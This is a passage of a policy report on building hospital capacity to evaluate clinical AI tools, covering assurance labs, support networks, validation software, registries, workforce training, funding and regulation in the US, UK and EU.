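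The service does no local validation, and vendors decide whether to publish their results, so hospitals may see only the favorable scores. It also opened with no models to test. Blum said some vendors' products were not ready, while others were already selling theirs and feared that another validation could cause trouble. Mount Sinai has also invested in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI requires its partners to disclose such conflicts of interest, but vendors can still withhold bad results.

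CHAI had by then dropped its original plan. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of 2025, after conversations with hospitals about the cost of overseeing AI. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson now calls the labs a mistake. CHAI had assumed that clinicians most wanted help before their hospital bought a tool, but clinicians cared more about monitoring the tool after it went live.

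CHAI therefore turned to companies that sell software for managing AI inside a hospital. One of them, Signal1, describes customers going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. Such software can help a hospital keep track of its tools but does not provide the independent test that CHAI had promised. In February 2026, CHAI asked these companies to stop saying it had certified them.

In May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks told a congressional hearing that the lab plan showed signs of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Gizmodo. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration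 seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Anderson replied that CHAI is neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper and wants to build trust through transparency.

The critics had grounds to question CHAI's independence. Fierce Healthcare found that founding health systems had pledged it $1.25 million and that, according to one startup, some startups shared revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee. But O'Neill and Makary wrote months after CHAI had dropped the labs, so their criticism cannot have caused the collapse. The unanswered question of who would pay and the lack of demand that Anderson describes are more likely causes.

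CHAI had fewer than ten staff in February 2026 and about 1,000 members active in its working groups, according to CHAI's *Building Trust, Together* (2026). It published playbooks on governing AI in May 2026 and on reviewing new tools in October. These can save a hospital from writing its own procedures, but somebody still has to carry them out. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that by December, CHAI's CEO, Anderson, was looking to state "sandboxes", supervised settings for testing AI. He now thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work.

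Others are trying smaller versions of the idea. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are working on a lab for predictive AI in cardiovascular and related diseases. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes a state measure that includes a pilot with up to five independent organisations to assess AI models. *Misaligned by design* proposes that existing medicines agencies, device certifiers and primary-care research networks host regional centres in the Nordic countries. This would keep the tests close to the local language and patients, which matters for tools that write notes in Finnish or Danish.

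The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, offers a different service, an AI certification launched in June 2026 that covers how an organisation manages data, monitors tools and trains staff (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Angus and colleagues found that most efforts to set standards for health AI address safety or whether an institution follows a process, but not whether the tools improve patients' health.

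### Support networks

A support network sends expertise to the hospital instead of testing tools elsewhere. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "hub-and-spoke" design. The hubs are experienced health systems, universities, law firms and technology companies. They help the spokes, such as small hospitals and clinics, choose a product, test it locally and monitor it. A coordinating centre matches hubs with spokes. A community hospital that wants a sepsis alert could get help from a health system that already runs one and legal advice from a law firm.

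The Health AI Partnership, the Duke-led network whose interviews an earlier section described, has tested this design since 2024. Its Practice Network began with four community health centres, in southern California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and one community hospital in North Carolina. Two sites chose to use AI note-writing tools, two chose products from their health record vendor, and one chose a medical device with FDA approval. The sites get monthly sessions on good practice, a seminar series and individual office hours with experts.

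Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports on the Arizona centre. Cortes, who led its application, expected staff to use AI on their own whether or not the centre had a plan, so she wanted rules to protect patients. She found the partnership through its free webinars, and one of its leaders encouraged her to apply. Centres that do not attend these webinars are less likely to hear about the partnership, though they may need its help more.

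Nobody outside the programme can yet say how well it works. Gulamali and colleagues, many of whom belong to the partnership, wrote in October 2025 that an independent evaluation was under way but had no findings yet. A useful evaluation would show whether the sites can now test a second tool with less help. It should also report how many hours hub staff spent helping, because they are the same scarce experts who check AI at Duke and elsewhere.

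Gulamali and colleagues cite the Regional Extension Centers as evidence that the design can work. The US government set these up in 2010 to help small and rural practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of such a system, compared with 58% of non-participants. But the centres may not have caused all of that gap, because practices that sign up for help with electronic records are likely to be keener on them already. It is also easier to check that a practice has installed a record system than that it has evaluated a model well. Gulamali and colleagues accept that AI programmes should measure safe and effective use rather than adoption.

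Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, distinguish networks that spread a settled practice from those that have to work out what good practice is. Telestroke programmes, which give rural hospitals access to specialists who already know how to treat a stroke, belong to the first group. Evaluating AI belongs partly to the second, so a hub cannot simply hand over a finished method. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, and hospitals disagree about how to define sepsis.

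The spokes also need staff. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each site have a team with five kinds of expertise.

| Expertise | Work at the site |
|---|---|
| Project management | Keeps the work on schedule and coordinates those involved |
| IT | Connects the tool to the record system and extracts data |
| Analytics | Evaluates the model and watches for drift |
| Clinical champion | Decides whether the tool meets a clinical need and wins over its users |
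| Senior executive | Judges the priority of the problem and provides money and staff |

Some of these people can come from a hub or a consulting firm. The analyst is the easiest to borrow, because an analyst can do much of the work remotely once somebody has extracted the data. The executive has to be local, and so does the champion, who must know the ward. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* offers a set of procedures for judging whether a tool could worsen health inequities, but warns that most organisations may be unable to afford the people and data these procedures require.

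The programme is also very small compared with the need. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals in the United States, so it would take 1,540 groups of five to reach them all. They want public funding to expand the model and hope that trained spokes will become hubs. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported in July 2026 that it was exploring the next step with North Carolina's Office of Rural Health.

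### Parent systems and regional hubs

A parent system can do more than an outside adviser because it already holds its hospitals' data and can order a tool switched off. At Mercy's hospital in Ada, the parent system's staff vet every tool. Independent clinics can create a similar arrangement by sharing a record system or a support organisation. The Iowa Primary Care Association gives 14 community health centres training, technical help and shared services, according to CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026). OCHIN, a non-profit that runs a shared record network for clinics serving poorer patients, lists local validation and AI governance among its services.

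If clinics share one record system, an engineer can match a model's inputs to the system's data once for all of them. Pooling patients also gives small hospitals more cases to test a tool on. For example, if 12 hospitals each have 1,000 admissions a year and 2% of the patients develop sepsis, each hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and the group has 240. A tool that catches about 80% of cases would catch about 16 at each hospital and 192 across the group.

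| | Sepsis cases in a year | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 20 | About 18 points either way |
| All 12 together | 240 | About 5 points either way |

The pooled result shows whether the tool works on average, but it can hide failure at one hospital. If sensitivity were 50% at one hospital and 80% at the other 11, the average would still be 77.5%. The hub should therefore also check each hospital's results. With 20 cases it can detect only a large failure, but it can also compare alert numbers, missing data and the timing of blood tests without waiting years for more sepsis cases. Calling the ward may explain an odd result faster than more statistical analysis would.

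A hub may also have to evaluate a model it built itself. The South Carolina Health Center Controlled Network has launched a risk model for community health centres, according to Center for Care Innovations' *Predict. Prevent. Perform*. Building one model for many centres is efficient, but a centre that relies on the network for both the model and its evaluation has no independent check. Two networks could solve this cheaply by testing each other's models.

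### Software that tests a tool on local data

In May 2024, Epic released Seismometer, free software that calculates how well a model performs on a hospital's own patients. Epic says it automates data collection and mapping, the slowest part of validation, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). A dashboard shows the results, including breakdowns by patient group. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* explains that anyone can download and change the code. An article reposted by UC San Diego adds that hospitals can use Epic's monitoring template and data format for models they built or bought elsewhere.

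Seismometer, Epic's open-source evaluation tool, could greatly help a hospital with one analyst, who would not have to write code for sensitivity, calibration and group comparisons for every new AI tool. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, has used Seismometer to validate its own sepsis model, according to This Week Health's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*. But Michigan has some of the most experienced evaluators in the country, so its success does not show that a hospital without such staff could use the tool as well. Epic publishes Seismometer largely as Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results, and a hospital still needs someone who can run them and understand the output.

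A vendor that supplies both the model and the test has a conflict of interest, and the test can produce a flattering result even if the vendor doesn't cheat. For example, if a testing program used the billing-based definition of sepsis that University of Michigan researchers criticised in Epic's first model, it would repeat the error on each hospital's own data, and the hospital would believe it had checked the model independently.

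Open code reduces this risk, because an outsider can find a bad default and correct it for everyone. A vendor's test is better than none. A hospital can protect itself by writing its own definition of the outcome before it opens the software, and by deciding which scores came early enough to help. A clinician should then trace about 20 patients from the chart to the dashboard by hand, which would take a few hours and catch many errors in dates and labels.

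Staff still have to choose the alert threshold and try out the alerts on the ward. Joyce and colleagues want each health system to keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI that lists each tool's intended users and the person accountable for it. Without an inventory, staff may run the test only on the tools they remember.

### Registries

A registry collects results from many sites so that hospitals can compare themselves with one another. Surgeons and cardiologists have long used national registries to improve care, and *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* suggests building similar ones for AI. Radiology is well suited to this because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan, which gives the registry an answer to compare with the AI's. The American College of Radiology runs an AI registry called Assess-AI.

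Comparing sites can help explain why a tool has got worse. If performance drops everywhere in the week of a software update, the update is the likely cause. If it drops at only one hospital, somebody should look for a new scanner or a change in that hospital's patients. A hospital working alone would see the same drop in both cases, and might spend weeks searching its own systems for a fault that came from the vendor's update.

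The radiologist's report is an imperfect check on the AI, though. A radiologist who has seen the AI's finding may be swayed by it, which would make the two agree more often than they should. When they disagree, somebody has to look at the scan again to find out which was wrong. Hospitals that volunteer for a registry may also have better staff and data than others, so an average hospital in the registry may be above average nationally.

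CHAI's registry instead collects "model cards", in which vendors describe their models. By January 2026, 36 health systems and AI companies supported the scheme. Buyers can use the cards to compare products and prepare questions. But vendors choose what to disclose, so buyers cannot rely on the cards to learn whether a tool has performed badly at other hospitals.

### How much of the evaluation can AI do?

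AI can now do much of the computing in an evaluation. Coding agents can write the database queries, calculate the measures and draw the calibration plots, which used to take an analyst days. They can also repeat an analysis in several ways with almost no extra work, so a hospital that uses one has little reason to count results only by stay or only by score.

The agent still needs facts that may not be in any document, such as which event each timestamp in the laboratory system refers to. Somebody who knows the hospital has to supply these facts and check the resulting table against real charts. If nobody at the hospital can follow the analysis, the hospital is relying on one AI system's work to approve another.

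Chart reading offers the clearest potential savings. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, a systematic review, includes a 2019 study of software that searched radiology reports for critical findings. The software found 69 of 75 (92% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 1% of the other reports (99% specificity). It followed fixed rules, and current language models are far more capable at interpreting text.

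Suppose a hospital uses software with that accuracy on 10,000 reports, of which 100 contain a critical finding. The software flags 191 reports, 92 of them correctly. At two minutes a report, a clinician can check the flagged ones in about six hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. But the software misses eight critical findings, which remain among the 9,809 unflagged reports. If the clinician also reads 300 of those at random, there is a 78% chance that the sample will include none of the eight. The hospital saves nearly all the reading time but cannot easily measure what the software missed.

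People also miss many complications. A 2023 study in the same review compared software with a conventional database of surgical complications at three centres. The software found 670 complications and the database listed 611, but the two lists overlapped by less than 30%. Together they must have contained at least 985 different complications, of which the software missed at least 315 and the database at least 374. Some of the software's extra cases may have been false alarms, but a hospital that tested a surgical risk model against either list alone could still get a badly wrong answer. The review concludes that AI broadens clinicians' review of complications but does not replace it.

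Generated text is harder to judge. In a 2025 study in the review, summaries written by a language model were more complete than the comparison summaries and needed fewer edits, but were more likely to contain invented content. An evaluator who counted only edits would have preferred the model's summaries and missed the more dangerous fault. According to the review, clinicians must verify such text.

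A second language model could do some of that verification. In the earlier example, clinicians spent 110 hours scoring 300 draft notes. Suppose the hospital keeps their scores as an answer key and confirms that the AI grader finds most of the same errors. After each update, the grader reads all 300 new drafts, and clinicians read only 120 of them, including every note it flags and a random sample of the rest. At ten minutes a note, that takes 20 hours. The first test and two updates would take 150 hours of clinicians' time instead of 330.

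The grader can miss the same things as the writer, especially if both use the same underlying model. If the writer omits a symptom because of a transcription error, a grader that reads the same transcript will not detect the omission. The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing a grader from another company, giving it the recording instead of the transcript, and planting known errors to see whether it finds them. None of the three studies above tested AI on a complete evaluation, from defining the outcome to deciding whether to use the tool.

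Monitoring for drift is easy to automate, but someone has to choose the alarm limits and investigate the alarms. Suppose a hospital checks three measures for each of 15 tools every week, or 2,340 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will get about 117 false alarms a year. Widening the limits to cut that chance to 0.27%, a common choice in industrial quality control, reduces the total to about six, but the hospital will notice a real decline later. AI can suggest a likely cause for an alarm, such as a renamed laboratory test, and a person at the hospital can then confirm it.

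### What sharing saves

This example uses assumed hours to estimate how much work hospitals could save by sharing reviews. Twenty hospitals each use the same 15 tools. A full review of one tool takes 200 hours, and a local check takes 30. The local check might include ten hours to extract and match the data, eight to read 40 charts, six to choose a threshold with ward staff and six to look over a silent trial. One FTE works 1,600 hours a year.

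If 20 hospitals each review the same 15 tools, at 200 hours per review, the work takes 60,000 hours, or 37.5 FTE. If they share one full review of each tool and each hospital spends 30 hours per tool on local checks, the work takes 12,000 hours (3,000 for the shared reviews and 9,000 for the local checks), or 7.5 FTE, which is 80% less.

But 9,000 of the remaining 12,000 hours are local. Each hospital needs 450 hours a year for its own checks, a little over a quarter of an FTE, divided among an engineer, a clinician and others. A large hospital can find that time easily, but a rural hospital with no data engineer would need a hub to lend it one.

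The saving also depends on how similar the hospitals are. In the table, each still uses 15 tools.

| Situation | Total hours | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full reviews | 60,000 | 37.5 |
| Shared reviews, local checks of 30 hours | 12,000 | 7.5 |
| Shared reviews, local checks of 100 hours | 33,000 | 20.6 |
| Shared reviews, local checks of 190 hours | 60,000 | 37.5 |
| Each tool used by only two hospitals, local checks of 30 hours | 39,000 | 24.4 |
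| No two hospitals use the same tool, local checks of 30 hours | 69,000 | 43.1 |

The saving disappears when a local check takes 190 hours, nearly as long as a full review. That could happen with a tool such as Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital tunes on its own patients, because a review of one hospital's version is weaker evidence about another's. Sharing takes more work than separate reviews when no two hospitals use the same tool, because each hospital must do a local check on top of a full review that no other hospital can use. Hospitals that want to share reviews would benefit from first agreeing on which tools to buy.

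These hours are assumptions, and published figures do little to make them more accurate. Stanford's two months per assessment is elapsed time, which cannot be converted into hours of work. The example also leaves out the work of coordinating 20 hospitals. A mistake in a shared review affects every hospital, whereas 20 separate teams would probably not all make the same mistake, so each hospital should still carry out its local check thoroughly.

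AI could reduce the benefit of sharing, because it is best at the parts of a review that hospitals can most easily share, such as writing the analysis code. If AI cut a full review from 200 hours to 40 but left the local check at 30, because people still have to read charts and talk to ward staff, separate reviews would take 12,000 hours and shared ones 9,600, a saving of only 20%. Local checks, which each hospital has to do for itself, would account for 9,000 of the shared total.

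## What would it take to build enough capacity?

Even if hospitals share reviews, each will have several hundred hours of local checking to do a year, so each needs a few people who can do it. Those people can learn the work only from supervisors with live AI projects. Once trained, they need time away from patients, jobs worth staying in and data they can use. Hospitals will provide these only if somebody pays for or requires them.

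### How long training would take

England has about 200 NHS trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. If each needs two trained clinicians, and the NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI keeps the 30 places a year that Fletcher reported in 2024, training 400 people would take just over 13 years, provided nobody left. If only the 120 or so trusts with acute hospitals need them, it would take eight years. The four cohorts that have already finished produced perhaps 90 graduates, which would save about three years if all of them stayed. But some of the places go to Scotland and Wales, so training enough people for England would take longer.

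Some graduates will leave, and even a small yearly loss matters. The table shows how many yearly cohorts it would take, at assumed loss rates, to go from no trained clinicians in the NHS to 400. The last column uses the first cohort's ratio of nine supervisors to 11 fellows.

| Places a year | Nobody leaves | 5% leave each year | 10% leave each year | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 22 | Never | 25 |
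| 60 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 49 |
| 120 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 98 |

If 10% of staff left each year, a workforce of 400 would lose 40 people. The fellowship trains only 30 a year, so the workforce would level off at 300. With 60 places a year, the NHS would reach 400 in 11 years and would then need 40 of those places to replace leavers.

### Supervisors and places to learn

Doubling the places would require about 24 more supervisors, each with a live AI project and time to teach. Good projects were scarce outside London in the first cohort, and most supervisors could not spare the planned hour a week. Placements work best where a team already exists. For example, Leeds Teaching Hospitals offered places for two fellows from August 2026 at a cancer centre with its own physicists, data scientists and engineers.

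The fellowship's director told King's Health Partners that graduates become "force multipliers" who build AI teams in their own services. If one graduate in five went on to supervise, a cohort of 30 would add six supervisors, enough for about seven more fellows. The programme could then grow by about 24% a year and double in a little over three years. If only one in ten became supervisors, doubling would take six years. But some graduates have never seen a tool go live and would not be ready to supervise a deployment.

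Academic medical centres could provide more of the teaching. Akbarialiabad, Grada and colleagues (2026) argue in *The New Gravity* that these centres should stop competing with industry to build the largest models and concentrate on work that includes independent validation. They want the centres to protect evaluators from sponsors' influence and guarantee evaluators' right to publish bad results. A centre that routinely did independent validation would have real evaluations for trainees to work on.

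The drawback is that the best-staffed hospitals would gain even more staff. The fellowship's director advises clinicians who want a career in a new field to find its few centres of excellence and get involved there. That advice is sensible for an individual, but a small hospital loses a clinician who trains at such a centre and never comes back. Funders could reserve places for clinicians from hospitals without an AI team and require the host to help them set up a project at their own hospital.

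### Hours away from patients

Funding for a fellow's two days a week stops when the year ends, and the fellow's employer then has to decide whether to keep paying for that time.

One day a week might be enough, since two clinicians with a day each would have 640 hours a year between them. In the earlier example, where 20 hospitals shared their full reviews, each hospital had 450 hours of local checks, some of which engineers and other staff would do. A trust that shared nothing would need far more hours.

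One day a week from 400 clinicians is equivalent to 80 full-time posts. Assuming a full-time senior clinician costs £150,000 a year with pension and taxes, that would cost £12 million a year. Two years of checking time would cost £24 million, slightly more than the £21 million the UK government announced in 2023 to roll out AI tools across the NHS.

The obvious objection is that waiting lists would grow, because those 80 FTE would otherwise treat patients. The patients who wait longer are also easier to identify than those whom a validation protects. A trust can reduce the loss of clinical time by giving clinicians only the work that requires one, such as reading disputed charts and choosing thresholds, and hiring analysts for the rest. It can also do fewer checks on low-risk tools, for which Joyce and colleagues suggest that user feedback and occasional reviews may be enough. That would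 leave more hours for higher-risk tools such as sepsis alerts.

### Jobs to stay for

Champions need a career path as well as a day a week for the work. Misra and colleagues argue that NHS career structures in clinical informatics do not cover them. Hospitals could appoint informatics leads with a general clinical background because electronic records and similar systems rarely needed an overseer with deep knowledge of one disease. But an AI tool that reads retinal scans needs an eye specialist to oversee it. The first champions came from academic medicine and fellowships, and Misra and colleagues propose a wider group, from several professions, working alongside the informaticians.

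Others have suggested a new clinical specialty, which would give champions a recognised title and a career path. But it could take them away from the field whose diseases they understand. The US experience with clinical informatics is also discouraging, because many fellowship places stay empty.

Misra and colleagues warn that vendors may recruit champions, but have no figures on how many leave. Akbarialiabad and colleagues cite analyses showing that a substantial share of new AI PhDs go to private laboratories. That is weak evidence about doctors and nurses, who have a clinical career to return to. The NHS's own record is more worrying, since more than half of its recent higher trainees in bioinformatics left. Four of the first 11 AI fellows were moving to another fellowship, which suggests temporary posts were easier to find than permanent ones.

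The fourth cohort's graduation in July 2026 included a careers fair for what Public Services Delivery Scotland calls an "emerging specialism in medicine". A fair helps only if employers have jobs to offer, so the home trust could promise each fellow, before the fellowship starts, a paid day a week for three years afterwards. But trusts with tight budgets might then refuse to release anyone, and applications could fall. Not every departure is a loss to patients either, because a former fellow who joins a vendor may improve a tool that hundreds of hospitals use.

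Turnover is also the best reason to train two champions per trust. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and the trust cannot replace them. After three years, a trust that started with one champion has a 27% chance of having none, compared with 7% for a trust that started with two. Across 200 trusts, about 54 would have no champion if each started with one, and about 15 if each started with two. Joyce and colleagues tell health systems to reassign responsibility for each tool whenever its owner changes jobs, which is possible only if someone else at the hospital understands the tool.

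### Data they can use

A trained evaluator can do little without someone to extract the records. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for a meeting at the American Medical Association, finds that health systems with consistent results from AI have dedicated implementation teams, data systems that work together, and leaders willing to pay for pilots that fail. Most health systems lack these. Failures rarely come from the model's performance alone, and tools also work poorly when they depend on manual data entry or on data scattered across several systems.

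Small hospitals are far from having this capacity. Laurence Coman, whose company Avo sells AI to about 30 rural hospitals, told Taylor that a critical access hospital might have a single biller who also does IT work. A hospital like that has nobody to extract the data and check it.

Joyce and colleagues propose building on the inventories of AI tools that many health systems already keep. Software could automatically send selected safety and governance data from these inventories to other hospitals, and each hospital would choose what to share and with whom. This would reduce the staff time that voluntary sharing takes. Hospitals with no inventory would benefit less, and someone would still have to set up the connection, though an electronic health record vendor could do that once for all its customers.

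Hospitals may also fear that a shared report of an AI error will be used in a lawsuit. Joyce and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider legal protection for hospitals that share safety information. This protection would encourage candour, but if it were too broad, injured patients could find it harder to learn what had happened to them.

### Public money

The Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years, is the largest current source of public money for AI in small US hospitals. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, report that many states are using part of it to expand AI among rural health organisations. They also write that several reports found little evidence that AI improves access to care or patients' health in rural areas, and that it is unclear how well states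 will track and share the results. The law allows states to spend the money on training and technical assistance for AI as well as on the tools, but sets no minimum share for either. It is unclear how much will reach the people who test the tools.

One percent of the programme would pay for almost all the local checks in the earlier example at each rural hospital. That share is $500 million, or $100 million a year, which divided among roughly 1,800 rural hospitals is about $55,000 each a year. If an evaluator costs $200,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, $55,000 pays for about 440 of the 450 hours in the example. The shared reviews would add another third to the cost. The calculation assumes that hospitals can find evaluators to hire. The funding also ends after five years.

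Newman Memorial, a critical access hospital in Shattuck, Oklahoma, shows why the money should cover measurement. It recently introduced software that turns recorded visits into notes. Its chief executive, Tom Vasko, told Taylor that the software lets clinicians see more patients and helps with billing. The hospital has not quantified these changes, even though Vasko sits on CHAI's advisory board and so has an interest in evaluation. Coman argues that AI for notes and billing can offset some of what rural hospitals will lose to cuts in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A hospital short of cash has little reason to spend more on testing such tools, even when it has good reason to buy them.

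Brian Whitacre, the Oklahoma economist who studied rural hospitals' use of AI, wants a "HITECH 2.0" to help rural hospitals adopt AI tools and evaluate them. Under the original HITECH Act of 2009, the federal government set aside $27 billion to encourage hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, plus billions more to train workers and help with installation. Whitacre expects the hospitals that adopt AI late to lose out.

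That expectation is the weak point in his case. Paying hospitals to install AI makes sense only if the tools work there, and there is little evidence that they do. The Digital Medicine Society estimates that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach lasting use, a figure that appears to come from a single journal article. If it is right, a hospital has to run an average of two and a half pilots for every tool it keeps. A programme that pays only for tools in use would leave the hospital to pay for the failed pilots and give it a reason to keep a bad tool running. Funders should pay the same for an evaluation whether the hospital adopts the tool or rejects it.

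Misra and colleagues, writing in 2024, count more than £100 million that the UK had committed to AI in the previous year, after hundreds of millions in earlier direct investment. They still found relatively few AI tools in clinical use, and consider the shortage of trained staff a key reason. Slow contracts and IT, which delayed several fellows' projects, probably matter as well. The £12 million a year for protected time would be small beside those sums, but it would have to continue every year, while most of the earlier money was one-off.

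Poorer countries have far fewer resources. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health announced a programme of about $75 million over five years for data science and health research in Africa, including training. That is about $15 million a year for several countries, compared with $10 billion a year for rural health in the United States. The programme was designed mainly to produce researchers, so a hospital that wants someone to test a chest X-ray tool would have to create the job and recruit one of them.

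### Rules that make evaluation someone's duty

Several rules and standards now call for hospitals or vendors to do part of this work, but none of those in the table provides money for it.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What a hospital has to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, and certification | Voluntary | Governance, local validation and monitoring, with no set number of posts |
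| US disclosure rule for record vendors | In force since January 2025; regulators have proposed dropping it | Nothing, though somebody has to read the disclosures |
| US civil-rights rule on decision support tools | Compliance due from May 2025 | Someone to look for discriminatory tools |
| EU AI Act, staff literacy | Applied from February 2025; the Commission has proposed softening it | Training for staff who use AI |
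| EU AI Act, duties on users of high-risk AI | Not yet in application for AI in medical devices | Trained overseers with authority to act |

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe it as non-binding and say it covers subjects including safety reporting and the assessment of risk and bias. It also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said hospitals should be able to use the guidance and the playbooks that will follow it "no matter their resource level" (Healthcare Innovation, *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*).

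Critical access hospitals can now apply for the certification developed from this guidance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. But the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme assesses an organisation's governance, not individual AI products. A hospital with good policies could therefore be certified and still run a sepsis alert that misses most cases. The policies may still help expose a staffing gap, because a committee that has to approve a validation plan will notice if the hospital has nobody to write one.

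The disclosure rule requires companies that make certified record software to give customers details of the predictive tools they supply as part of it. These details, often called a "model card", cover how the vendor developed, trained and validated the tool, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. The rule is especially relevant to rural hospitals, which Whitacre found were almost twice as likely to use their record vendor's models as to build their own or hire another developer. A hospital with no data scientist can at least read which patients' data the vendor used and ask whether those patients resemble its own.

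In December 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies record software, proposed dropping the model cards as part of a wider deregulation that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In late August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still listed the change as proposed. If the office adopts it, vendors could stop providing the cards immediately, because ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* says the change would take effect on the date of the final rule.

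ONC's first reason has some merit, since disclosures don't help patients if nobody reads them, and hospitals without evaluators are the least likely to read them. But this is also a reason to train staff to read them. Hospitals receive the disclosures for free, and without them would have to rely on what vendors volunteer. Larger systems with their own analysts could still test the tool themselves, so losing the disclosures would mostly hurt hospitals that cannot do their own testing.

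A 2024 US civil-rights regulation directly requires hospitals that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use characteristics such as race or sex in ways that could discriminate, and to reduce the risk. The term "reasonable efforts" gives a small hospital some leeway but leaves it unsure how much testing is enough.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further on staffing. Organisations that use AI must take steps to make sure their staff understand it well enough for their work. Those that use high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An IT manager who has no power to switch the tool off would not meet this requirement. These organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report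 serious incidents. But the Act does not require a hospital to validate a tool on its own past patients, so a hospital could comply and still not know how many cases the tool misses.

The original timetable applied the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. It also proposed replacing employers' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. On either timetable, the high-risk rules for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. A delay gives hospitals more time to train staff, but it also weakens a manager's case for hiring now.

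Britain may be moving towards firmer duties. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, examined accountability and the governance of organisations that use AI devices, as well as the devices themselves. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The MHRA also opened applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock test programme, which will study how to monitor AI devices after they reach the market, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting the recommendations does not by itself create hospital posts, and trusts will need to know who will pay for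 them before they can hire.

### Duties without money, and money without duties

An unfunded duty to evaluate AI would be easiest to meet for hospitals that already do the work, such as Duke and Stanford, which could document what their teams do now. An independent rural hospital would have to hire from a small pool of specialists, pay a consultant or stop using AI. Joyce and colleagues warn that limited access to expert staff could widen gaps between health systems, and that poorer ones need technical support to avoid an "AI divide". Strict rules for official tools could also push clinicians towards unofficial ones. The Digital Medicine Society reports that many clinicians already turn to consumer AI when their employer offers nothing suitable, usually without anyone at the hospital checking it.

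Those who favour a duty can reply that hospitals have had years to hire evaluators voluntarily, and many have not. Nong's team thought one reason was a belief that nobody required the work. Evaluation also brings in no revenue, so a finance director can always postpone it. Joyce and colleagues note that Medicare's conditions for taking part, accreditation and payment programmes all reinforce ordinary patient safety. They suggest using Medicare's quality measures to reward hospitals that build systems for managing AI risk, but it is difficult to choose what to measure. If hospitals earn the reward for having a committee and a policy, they will set these up without necessarily managing risk better, and the richest hospitals will collect the money first.

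The 2009 records law combined the two approaches. For several years the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, and from 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those that had not. A similar sequence for AI could begin with tools bought with public money. A state that uses its rural health grant to pay for a sepsis alert could require and fund a local check before the alert goes live. At $125 an hour, the 30-hour check in the earlier example would cost $3,750. The state could hire a regional team to help with the checks and publish the results, including the rejections, so the next hospital would know what to look for.

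This approach would not cover tools that hospitals buy with their own money, and a 30-hour check is too short for a model that each hospital has to tune. It would also fail if the state set the deadline before the regional team existed. Champions need at least two years before a tool goes live, so a government that wants hospitals to meet a duty in 2029 would have to start paying for staff in 2027.
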